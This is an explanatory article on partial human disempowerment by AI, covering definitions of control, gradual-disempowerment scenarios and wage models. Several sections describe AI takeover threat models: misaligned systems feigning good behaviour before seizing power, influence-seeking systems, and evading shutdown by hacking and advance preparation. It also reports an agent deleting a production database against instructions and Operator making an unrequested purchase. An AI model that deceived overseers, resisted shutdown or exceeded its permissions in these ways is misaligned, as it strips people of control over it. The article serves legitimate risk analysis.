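# Partial human disempowerment: the stages between today's reliance on AI and the loss of human control

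## Human control and the two ends of the path

Partial human disempowerment is a condition in which people have lost some, but not all, of their influence over outcomes that matter to them because artificial intelligence (AI) now does work or makes decisions that once needed people. AI safety researchers, who study how AI could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it, have written mostly about complete disempowerment, in which people can no longer direct what happens at all. There are many stages between the present and that condition. The literature on them is young and contains far more argument than measurement.

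### Influence, control and delegation

Suppose a hospital buys scheduling software. At first, the software fills the appointment book and the staff rota, and a head nurse who dislikes the result changes it. Later, the hospital lets the software triage patients in the emergency department, ranking them by urgency. Nurses may overrule the ranking but seldom do when forty people are waiting. Eventually, the software picks the drug and the dose, and a doctor signs the prescription. Each step is a delegation, meaning that the hospital hands a task or decision to an AI system, with or without human review.

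Influence is the ability of people, alone or together, to change what happens. A nurse who can get one patient seen sooner has influence. Control is the broader ability to set a goal, see whether things are on track, and act effectively when they are not. The hospital's managers may still set the goal that nobody with chest pain waits longer than ten minutes, but they cannot independently check whether it is met if their only figures on waiting times come from the triage software. And if nobody on the night shift has ranked patients by hand for years, the staff can do little about a problem even when they see it.

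*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control similarly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that come true without anyone acting, such as the sun rising. The paper gives four requirements for control. Someone must be able to set and reset goals. The system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbs it, which cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and organisms) calls requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. Control also exists at different levels, so a hospital ward can lose control of its rota while the hospital still controls waiting times.

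Most writing on AI uses "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that people cannot effectively direct or stop AI systems. Definitions differ on whether the loss must be permanent. People can lose control in the broader sense while keeping it in the narrower one. For example, a hospital might be free to switch off its software at any time but be unable to treat its patients without it. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when a court receives more fake evidence than it can handle.

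Delegation is not in itself a loss. Most people cannot light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but matches have made them better at lighting fires. It is less clear whether medicine works the same way. Chin and colleagues cite research on endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, in which continuous use of AI contributed to a fall in their detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. That is evidence of fading skill in one procedure. It becomes a loss of control only if the hospital cannot rely on the software and has nobody left who would notice when it fails.

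Disempowerment is a loss of influence over outcomes that matter to those who lose it. The best-known definition, from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is stricter and applies only to people who cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. That definition describes an end state, so an account of the earlier stages also has to specify who has lost influence, how much, and over what.

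### Three possible losers

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a shorthand scale for effective human agency, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), with the caveat that the number doesn't specify who holds that influence. This matters because three different groups can lose influence.

At the smallest scale, individual users can lose control. A patient who cannot find out why the software ranked her ninth has lost some control, even if the hospital as a whole runs better. So has a person who can no longer do without AI what he used to do alone. Liu and colleagues ran three randomised trials, described by Chin and colleagues, in which participants worked on fraction problems and reading passages with an AI assistant that was then withdrawn without warning. On the fractions, those participants then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who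 never had the assistant, and they gave up more often. The trials measured performance immediately after withdrawal, so they bear on short-term dependence and not on lasting decline.

The second possible loser is most citizens of a country. Suppose the health ministry installs the same triage software everywhere, and voters who disagree with its priorities find that no official can change them. Other people may gain control as these citizens lose it. Chin and colleagues point out that a government can use AI to strengthen its own control at the expense of the people it governs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a few power-seeking people could use AI of only intermediate ability to seize and entrench complete control over a country. The essay argues that this danger would arise earlier than a takeover by AI systems themselves, because a takeover is easier when the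 AI is helping people who already hold substantial power.

Humanity as a whole loses control only when the people who first gained power from AI lose it too. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this could happen. A financial firm adopts AI trading and beats its rivals, a politician with AI advisers wins elections, and their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems and the share price falls, while officials discover that they do not understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. In this account the same people gain at first and lose later, which is one reason to ask when any claim about disempowerment is supposed to hold.

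Gains and losses of control also don't have to balance. Chin and colleagues report that three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025. A fault at one of them could make a great many firms lose control on the same day without anyone else gaining it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, considers how losses in the smallest group might add up to losses in the largest. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If the output of these teams expresses values that people working alone would not have expressed, and the teams win anyway because they are faster, then important work drifts away from human values even though humans are still involved in all of it. This argument is a conjecture about competition, and it depends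 on both conditions.

### The starting point

People have never fully controlled the large systems they live in. A shopper can reliably buy coffee without directing the growers, shippers and baristas, because they find it worth their while to provide it. Markets and governments have also often acted against the public. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape policy and attitudes. Chin and colleagues argue that shaping the conditions under which others act, as a shepherd does with a dog and a flock, is an imperfect but real kind of control. They are responding to some writers who conclude that nobody can lose control that nobody ever had, and to others who hold that outsiders can only disturb a complex social system, never steer it. Chin and colleagues seem right, because unless we count this partial influence as control, we can't distinguish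 a society that has lost some control from one that has lost nearly all of it.

People already had only partial control of the world when they began using AI, mainly as a tool. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues judged that people had handed only a small share of economic choices to algorithms, in product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that individual human decisions still guided most economic activity. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, from October 2026, makes a similar judgement about war, that people take part in all or most decisions, even where AI contributes. Neither source gives figures, and a person who takes part in a decision may have little influence on it. Still, no source here places the world close to the far end of the path, where humans have lost control.

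### Abrupt takeover and slow loss

The far end of the path, the loss of human control, is usually described in two versions. In the first, AI systems seize decisive power quickly, at an identifiable time. These systems are superintelligent, meaning that they far exceed the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, and misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. They may behave well for a time to deceive people before they act to secure a lead that nobody can contest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a review, reports that people who hold this view expect an outcome incompatible with human civilisation and human life, though they think the details are impossible to predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the review quotes, argued that the loss would be permanent because such a system would prevent people from replacing it or changing its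 preferences.

In the second, slower version, people hand over one task after another, each time for a good reason, until they have little left to decide. "It could feel like a convenience, a relief," says Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. This version doesn't require poverty or death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists permanent disempowerment separately from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, since people might remain numerous and prosperous yet have no say in where civilisation goes.

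### From Christiano to Kulveit

The slow version predates the current debate. In 2002 Bostrom described a "whimper", in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values over a long time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano tied the idea to machine learning in a March 2019 post, *What failure looks like*, which gives a two-part account of failure. He thought failure would probably not look like the stereotyped catastrophe, in which a malicious system takes its creators by surprise.

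The first part is about the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured easily over a short time. A campaign can find out by experiment what gets Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether he should, which takes an understanding of what kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes the first sort of task much easier and so widens the gap. Institutions then pursue proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about, and the proxies stop matching what they stand for. A police force sets out to reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, and eventually does so by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints. For a while people notice and fix the proxies. As the whole system grows more complex, fixing them becomes too hard for human reasoning and is left to the same trial and error. Meanwhile people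 really are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. A state that slows the process falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this going out with a whimper, and he doubted that there would be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

The second part concerns systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that sought influence would score well because good scores are a way to get it. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems, though he found it very plausible that it would happen by default. Early on, these systems would gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Once society had become so dependent that it could not recover if many automated systems failed together, the influence-seeking systems would no longer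 benefit from behaving well. In the "bang", a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off the first failures, and each failure makes the next more likely. In a quieter variant, military leaders issue an order one day and find that nothing happens.

The abrupt and gradual scenarios overlap. Christiano's "bang" is sudden, but it happens only after people have slowly become dependent on AI. He also argued that if AI improves fast enough, the same failures happen inside one laboratory before anyone has deployed the systems widely, and the result looks more like the stereotype of an AI takeover. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he described the slow path as mass hiring. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion artificial employees, those employees are together far more powerful than the people, who in time can no longer undo the change.

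Other writers later developed the idea. In 2023, Critch and Russell imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need people as workers or customers. Kasirzadeh proposed an "accumulative" kind of AI risk. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues gave the slow path its present name, "gradual disempowerment". The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of their paper that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

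Christiano wrote about what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the slow loss of human control could happen even if every AI system does what its operator asks. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, through votes and purchases, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Replacing people with AI weakens both this steering and the systems' dependence on people. A system that has stopped serving human interests can then pull others away from them too, as when companies use their wealth to shape the law. Firms, officials and consumers following their own incentives are enough to cause all this, even if no AI system seeks power.

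The disagreement about this argument is mainly about how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be, rather than whether the steps are conceivable. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are. It lists several replies, including that advanced AI that people have made safe in other respects might help them solve this problem too, and that a future managed by benevolent AI systems might be nearly as good as the alternatives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they share the assumption that technological progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalls, or if people stay cheaper than machines in enough kinds of work, a society could stop partway along the path, having lost some influence but not heading for catastrophe. Partial disempowerment would then be a lasting condition, worth understanding for its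 own sake.

### Why the middle of the path matters

Researchers can study the intermediate conditions, though nobody can observe either end state or test it by experiment. They can compare a hospital that has delegated triage to AI with one that has not, or follow one hospital for ten years. Boudreaux suggests measuring how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system covers.

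The middle stages may also be when people can still intervene effectively. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can step in. The paper finds little promise in checkpoints that come after superintelligence exists, such as withholding resources, refusing access to weapons or switching the system off. A superintelligence could probably obtain resources without human help, gain access to weapons by hacking, and prepare for a shutdown in advance. These arguments assume an extremely capable system with hostile aims. In the slow version, late opportunities to intervene are lost for a different reason, because anyone who holds back loses to competitors who do not.

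*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses separate symbols for two easily confused properties of an intermediate condition. A low value of the first means that people have little influence in a given state, and a low value of the second means a high estimated probability that they lose it for good. If a hospital's nurses nearly always follow the software but practise manual triage every month, they have little influence now but a fair chance of getting it back. Another hospital, where doctors dispute the software's recommendations daily but the last people able to work without it are about to retire, may be in more danger.

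Even visible signs can be hard to interpret. If nurses never override the ranking, they may have given up, or the ranking may be good. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish useful assistance from harmful displacement, and where the thresholds lie, as open research questions. Christiano also argued that a society that deals promptly with every small failure may never have a medium-sized one, and so may get no clear warning before it reaches the point where it could not recover.

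## Stages of partial loss of control

A few years from now, a parliament could still debate and vote, and voters could still remove its members, while an AI system drafts nearly every law. Nearly every member would ask an AI adviser what a bill would do and how to vote on it. Nobody would have seized power, and nobody would be obviously worse off. Researchers have published three schemes that bear on how far such a country would have gone towards losing control. The answers differ mainly because one scheme orders the conditions people end up in, another orders the damage that AI failures do, and the third sorts the parts of control that can fail.

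### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues divide the gradual loss of human control into two stages. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off in absolute terms while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms through their own influence. They describe both stages for the economy, culture and the state, and all six descriptions are projections.

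In the economy, relative disempowerment looks like a boom. Wages fall towards zero as a share of national income, but people live comfortably on investments, government transfers or a basic income. AI systems control a growing share of the economy's resources and decisions. Eventually, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as vast computing centres running calculations that no human understands or wants.

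In absolute economic disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities even though their country is richer than ever by official measures. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Firms stop maintaining the supply chains that people need, because human customers have too little money to matter. Some goods, especially entertainment, could still be abundant, so a person might have endless company in a virtual world but be unable to pay for heating.

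Kulveit and colleagues compare cultural disempowerment to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many of them make more elaborate traditional art, spread cultural knowledge more widely and build stronger ties between tribes, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position. People would still write songs, but AI would make most of the music anyone hears, and some songwriters would write for AI listeners. Kulveit and colleagues don't think this is obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would find it harder to correct a harmful turn. At the absolute stage, people can no longer understand the culture around them, or it actively harms them. Destructive ideologies have always needed living followers, which limited how much they could harm those followers, but an ideology that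 AI systems spread and sustained would not have that limit.

At the relative stage, a state may work very well. Crime and petty corruption fall, public services improve and elections continue, but citizens can't follow the reasons for decisions, and anyone reviewing an AI decision may need more AI to do it. At the absolute stage, the state pursues its own survival, treats people as threats or inconveniences, and removes human judgement from its procedures because it slows them down.

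The imaginary parliament matches the relative stage almost exactly. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Those who lose influence are mostly voters, whose representatives still make the decisions but leave more and more of the judgment to AI.

The border between the two stages is blurred, however. The paper places government that citizens struggle to understand at the relative stage, and law that citizens can't navigate without AI at the absolute stage. A country could reach that absolute stage while everyone was fed, housed and free to speak. In the economy, the paper's account of absolute disempowerment covers both people who can't afford food and people who have no part in economic decisions "at any level". Someone could lose all influence and still live in comfort, which the paper compares to the situation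 of cattle on an industrial farm.

### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to give policymakers a definition of loss of control that they could act on. They found that the official definitions differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, already happens. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

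The Apollo researchers therefore reviewed 130 works for descriptions of loss of control. They kept passages that explained in causal detail how an outcome came about and that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of the term. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate how much harm the outcome would cause. Four of those ended in human extinction. Two involved failures of critical infrastructure, two involved engineered pandemics, and one each involved war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

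The researchers then plotted the 12 scenarios by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI system from doing more and by halting what it has already set in motion. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall, which doesn't stand the fallen ones back up. A harm can therefore score low on persistence and still be impossible to repair.

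Scenarios in the literature rarely come with figures for either quantity, so the researchers used economic loss as a proxy. They reasoned that disasters generally cost more when they hurt more people, and that long blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises cost more than short ones. About half the estimates came from existing research on similar events, and the rest were the researchers' own rough calculations. They converted dollars into a score with a logarithmic formula:

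score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The score runs from 0 for a loss of $1 to 100 for a loss of $550 trillion, and each tenfold increase in the loss adds nearly 7 points. The smallest loss among the 12 scenarios, $30 billion, scores about 71.

Stix and colleagues based the lower boundary of the range that matters on a 2011 risk assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security. That assessment counted a flood or an earthquake as a national-level event if direct losses exceeded $100 million, and a cyberattack on data if losses reached $1 billion. They took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They found no accepted figure for that, so their line there is only illustrative.

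These two boundaries separate three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers harm below the lower threshold that people can stop easily. In one real case, a coding system wiped a company's production database after users had told it to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at high cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people manage to take the systems offline.
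- **Strict loss of control** covers damage that is both maximal and permanent, chiefly human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation. The researchers inferred that experts do not mean minor incidents when they talk about loss of control, and they left deviations out of the rest of their analysis. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because they had searched for works about the implications of future AI, and someone writing a detailed scenario on that subject is unlikely to choose a minor incident such as a deleted database. They also acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, so it may be overrepresented among the 12.

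A more serious limitation is that the researchers used the same cost estimate on both axes, because the scenarios gave so little information about persistence. Every point therefore falls on the diagonal, and the graph measures only estimated cost. Stix and colleagues say that severity and persistence can differ but are roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios. That may be true, but the method could not have identified a harm that is mild but impossible to stop.

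Gradual disempowerment might look like this kind of harm, but a footnote excludes human disempowerment from the report's scope because of its "uncertain nature". The choice makes sense for a method that needs to put a price on outcomes. It also means that the parliament has no place on the graph, since nothing has gone wrong there yet. If the drafting system inserted a clause against instructions and a clerk deleted it, that would be a deviation. If a faulty tax clause cost the country $5 billion and took months to undo, that would be a bounded loss of control. Until something like this happens, the report's nearest term is a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have enough access, permissions and capability that one failure could cause loss of control, though drafting and advising alone might not qualify.

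### Control in parts

Chin and colleagues ask who is trying to achieve which goal, and which requirement for control has failed, instead of proposing a series of stages. They define control using a function, f(g, s), which returns "yes" when the system s can reliably achieve the goal g. Someone controls a goal if the function returns "yes" for at least one system available to them. A parliament can therefore control one goal but not another, even when the first is part of the second.

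The ability to set goals can fail completely, as it does for a patient in a coma, or in only one area, as it does for a government deadlocked on a single bill. It can also fail when a goal can't be changed once it is set. The imaginary parliament still has the legal power to set goals, because it can pass whatever it likes. But in practice, if the AI adviser also proposes which problems deserve a bill, members choose among options they did not come up with. And if the AI-drafted laws refer to one another so densely that nobody dares to repeal one, the parliament can set new goals but can't drop old ones.

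The parliament is probably weakest at sensing, which means finding out what is going on. Chin and colleagues give the example of a bus company that plans its routes using data from its timetable app. Elderly passengers rarely use the app, so the company cuts routes they depend on and sees nothing wrong in its figures. Members of parliament are in the same position if their only explanation of a bill comes from the system that drafted it.

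A formal approval process may not ensure that people review what they approve. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that an AI tool had allegedly written. According to Chin and colleagues, the promotion went through a four-stage approval process involving seven people. Some signed without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The case shows that an organisation can collect all the human signatures it requires without anyone having looked at the material, though one marketing failure is poor evidence about legislatures, which have opposition parties and a watching press.

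A correct intervention can come too late, even though the power to intervene seems to be the part of control least at risk. Members of a parliament can still amend, reject and repeal laws, but if they review a law only once a year, they may not keep up with rules that AI rewrites every week.

Variety is the range of responses available to a system. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety). A boiler powerful enough to heat a house in a blizzard won't do so if someone has capped its output to save fuel. Similarly, a parliament that could reject any bill but never does has high intrinsic variety but little effective variety. If the last lawyers who can draft a bill without AI retire, its intrinsic variety falls too. Too many demands at once can also exceed what a system can handle. An office that easily handles one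 freedom-of-information request may fail when a thousand arrive on the same day, and members of parliament might cope with ten AI-drafted bills a month but not three hundred.

Finally, the goals of an institution's parts may stop matching the goals of the whole. If the government judges the drafting system by how many of its bills pass, the system might produce bills that are easy to vote for instead of bills that work. The parliament could then fail to make laws that work even if every member did their job properly.

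A parliament could lose control over the wording of laws but keep control over its larger aims, such as reducing child poverty, just as a hospital could lose control of a ward's rota but not of its waiting times. Losses at a low level sometimes spread upwards, though, and can do so abruptly. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments ruptured, but the iceberg ruptured five. Nobody knows how many low-level losses a legislature could sustain before it lost control of its larger aims.

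Whether control is being lost also depends on whose control is being assessed. A new member with an AI adviser may understand far more legislation than she would have alone. At the same time, the parliament as a body may be losing control, and the prime minister's office may be gaining it if its staff write the system's instructions. Chin and colleagues give no method for combining these into an overall judgment. They also deliberately let the meaning of "reliably" achieving a goal vary with context, so two observers could agree on every fact about the parliament and still disagree about whether it is in control.

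### Where the schemes agree and disagree

Small changes to the parliament make the differences clearer. The verdicts below apply the three schemes to four versions of it.

| Version of the parliament | Stage of disempowerment | Degree of loss of control | Parts of control affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members read the AI drafts, often amend them and sometimes reject them | Little or none | No event to classify | Members have delegated the wording and kept the rest |
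| Members pass nearly every draft and rely on AI to explain it | Relative, in the state | No event to classify | Sensing and effective variety |
| As above, and a drafting error costs $5 billion before members manage to repeal it | Still relative | Bounded | Sensing failed for a time, and intervention worked late |
| AI-drafted law removes basic freedoms, and neither members nor voters can undo it | Absolute, in the state | Unclear, because the harm has no obvious price | Nearly all, for both members and voters |

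All of the schemes allow for losses well short of catastrophe, and in each of them people can start losing control without a superintelligence. Extinction would count as a complete loss under any of them, since extinct people have no influence and set no goals.

The two papers differ most on a society that is rich, peaceful and permanently powerless. Kulveit and colleagues treat this as the extreme form of relative disempowerment, and call it an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls. Stix and colleagues describe their upper boundary as the point where humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense". Read literally, that description fits the same society, which would make it the worst case for Stix and colleagues but the milder stage for Kulveit and colleagues. Yet the Apollo method would never detect it, because the economy would be growing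 and the estimated loss would be zero.

The two accounts also differ on whether a loss of control is bad by definition. Kulveit and colleagues order their stages by how badly things go for people. Chin and colleagues define control without requiring that the goals be good, and they cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argued that control over other people, as in slavery, is not good to have. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a parliament that could no longer use its laws to persecute a minority would have lost control, even though most people would welcome the change.

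### Is the path a single line?

We often can't say which of two societies is further along in losing control, even though words like "stage" and "degree" suggest that we can. Suppose one country has the AI-advised parliament but an ordinary labour market, where most adults earn their living. Another has automated most of its work and pays everyone a generous income, but its legislators write their own laws and regularly defy their advisers. The first has lost more influence in politics, and the second has lost more in the economy. We can say that one society is further along than another only if it has lost at least as much influence in every domain and more in at least one. Otherwise, the answer depends on how much weight we give each domain.

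Kulveit and colleagues accept that the economy, culture and the state may drift away from human interests at different speeds. They doubt that the gaps will last, because drift in one domain can cause drift in the others. If they are right, the domains tend to converge, and a single scale becomes a fair approximation in the long run. It would still be a poor guide to the middle stages, when the domains are furthest apart.

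Societies can also skip stages. The definition of absolute disempowerment doesn't require a long, comfortable stage of relative disempowerment first. Kulveit and colleagues point out that, long before AI, states revoked rights and seized property within a few years. A government with automated police might take away basic freedoms while its citizens still had jobs and influence as consumers. Stix and colleagues expect that an event in one of their categories could cascade into another. They add that people may not be able to identify when they lose control, particularly in advance, so a society could pass through a stage without noticing it.

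An organisation can reverse a partial loss of control. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it cut its workforce. Service quality fell, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive later conceded the company had gone too far and promised to hire people again. Police forces in some places have also stopped using live facial recognition after errors. These reversals happened inside single organisations, over a short time, when the people needed to replace the AI were still available. They provide little evidence about whether a whole country could do the same.

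For these reasons, a profile describes a society's position more accurately than a point on a line does. A profile for the parliament would show that the country is at the relative stage in politics, has so far avoided any large failure, and is weakest in its ability to find out what its own laws do.

### Did people ever have control?

One objection to all three schemes, which Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021), is that people cannot lose control they never had. Watson and Brezovec (2025) hold that social systems reproduce themselves according to their own logic, so outsiders can only disturb them. In their view, politics resembles a turbulent ecology more than a machine, and control is a fantasy. People can instead practise "attunement", intervening in ways that fit how a system already works.

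The objection has some force against the parliament case. Long before AI, legislators voted on bills they had not read. Government lawyers drafted much of the text, lobbyists suggested some of it, and party leaders told members how to vote. If AI systems take over from the lawyers and party leaders, members may only be exchanging one dependence for another.

People were not fully in charge. Chin and colleagues say that absolute control is impossible for anyone, because no goal is certain, no control loop is perfect, no system can respond to everything, and anyone who works through other people gives up some control to them. They also note that attunement is very close to their own idea of indirect control, like the shepherd's. To that extent, the two sides disagree only about terminology.

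The best reply is that showing a loss only requires comparing a member's influence before and after. In the old parliament, a member puzzled by a clause could question the lawyer who wrote it, get a second opinion from someone with different training, and complain to a minister who could dismiss the lawyer. If she can do equivalent things in the new parliament, and they work as well, she has lost nothing and the objection succeeds. Otherwise, she has lost influence, however little she had to begin with.

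This reply works for people and institutions with a clear before and after, but it is less convincing for humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues themselves say that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop, and that its goals emerge from the interactions of billions of people. It is hard to say when humanity was ever able to set a goal and reliably achieve it. The objection is therefore strongest at the scale of all humanity, where warnings about losing control are most common.

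Kulveit and colleagues start from the more modest claim that economies, states and cultures have been "fairly aligned" with people, partly because these systems depended on people. That alignment could weaken even if humanity never steered these systems. No society has ever run without people, so nobody has been able to observe how much of the alignment came from that dependence.

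## How reliance on AI weakens people's hold on the economy, the state and culture

A city's bus drivers can influence it by voting against a mayor who cuts their pay and by choosing where they spend their money. The buses also don't run without them, so any mayor has to keep them reasonably content. If the city buys self-driving buses, the drivers keep their votes but can no longer stop service by striking. Those who lose their jobs also have less to spend and less to give to a political campaign.

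Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how far an institution gives people what they want. They call it explicit when it comes from people's deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and buying, and implicit when it comes from the institution's need for human labor. Automation removes that need. It also weakens votes, strikes and purchases, which get much of their force from what people earn and what they can refuse to do.

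It is uncertain how much weaker people's position would become, and economists have come closest to calculating an answer.

### Why firms replace people

For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to paying for labour, and household spending makes up about 70% of output. The economy is mostly people producing things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to replace workers with AI even if their managers would rather not, because competitors that automate can undercut them. A human expert needs years of training, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also owe human staff a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but have few such obligations when they use AI.

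Expectations about AI can speed up reliance on it. A student who thinks AI will soon translate contracts is unlikely to spend five years learning legal German. If enough students make that choice, law firms will run short of translators and need the AI more.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. Whether they can do so again depends on which tasks AI can do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that even a new job such as writing instructions for AI consists of old elementary tasks, like reading an answer and deciding whether to try again. If machines can do all the elementary tasks, inventing new jobs won't keep people in work.

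### Why wages can rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh model the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into tiny tasks of differing complexity. People can do all of them, while machines can do only those below a level of complexity that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

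A restaurant, for example, needs both cooking and serving. When machines learn to cook, the kitchen produces more meals, and each waiter becomes more valuable because serving now limits how many meals the restaurant can sell. The cooks then become waiters. Eventually there are enough waiters to carry every meal the machines can make, and one more waiter is worth no more than one more machine.

In the model, K is the amount of capital (the machines), L is the amount of labour, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. As long as labour is scarce, firms use machines wherever they can and people everywhere else. Each automated task then gets K/Φ units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. Workers earn more than machines until these two amounts are equal, which happens when

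Φ = (K/L) ÷ (1 + K/L)

One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. The figures below follow from their formulas for that example, with strongly complementary tasks and overall productivity set to 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Capital per automated task | Labour per remaining task | Total output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
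|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | over 99% |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 85% | 11.8 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Wages rise until machines can do slightly over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%, even though there are still tasks that only people can do. Automation raises pay by increasing output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it lowers pay by pushing displaced workers into those tasks. Automating another 1% of all tasks adds about 2% more labour to each remaining task when half are left, and about 11% when only a tenth are left.

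Total output keeps growing until the threshold, so it is not a warning sign of the collapse. Wages are also higher just before the collapse than at any earlier time. They then fall to where they were before any automation, rather than to zero, in an economy eleven times larger.

This example holds the amount of capital fixed. In reality, owners build more machines, which makes workers scarce again, so the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. In the version of the model where some tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages collapse for good only if the share of unautomated tasks shrinks faster than 18% a year, given Korinek and Suh's parameter values.

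*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises simulations in which wages depend on how fast machines take over human tasks. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages and output both grow indefinitely, with output rising at about 2% a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, and wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year. The paper concludes that policy has to be adaptable because the path to AGI is so uncertain.

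In one extension, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, and wages eventually collapse even when automation is slow. In another, a society could keep wages growing by choosing to reserve enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

The model shows that wages could rise today and still collapse later, but not that a collapse is likely, since nobody knows how complex the hardest human tasks are for machines. It also treats the whole population as one household that owns all the capital, so it can't show who would lose influence.

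### Comparative advantage and capital ownership

Economists often reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because her time is worth more in court. Likewise, people could do the work where AI's advantage over them is smallest.

In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone still works after wages collapse, some at tasks that machines could also do. But they earn only what a machine would cost for the same work, so they have little bargaining power. Even that wage might not be enough to live on if AI systems bid up the price of necessities. Comparative advantage is therefore a good reason to expect that people will still have work, but not that they will keep their income and bargaining power.

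A stronger reply is that people could own the machines. In the example above, a household that owned all the capital would receive all eleven units of output, whatever happened to wages. Kulveit and colleagues respond with Millidge's (2025) argument that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is only partly convincing, because the aristocrats owned land and lost out to people who owned factories, whereas someone with a share in every company would have owned both.

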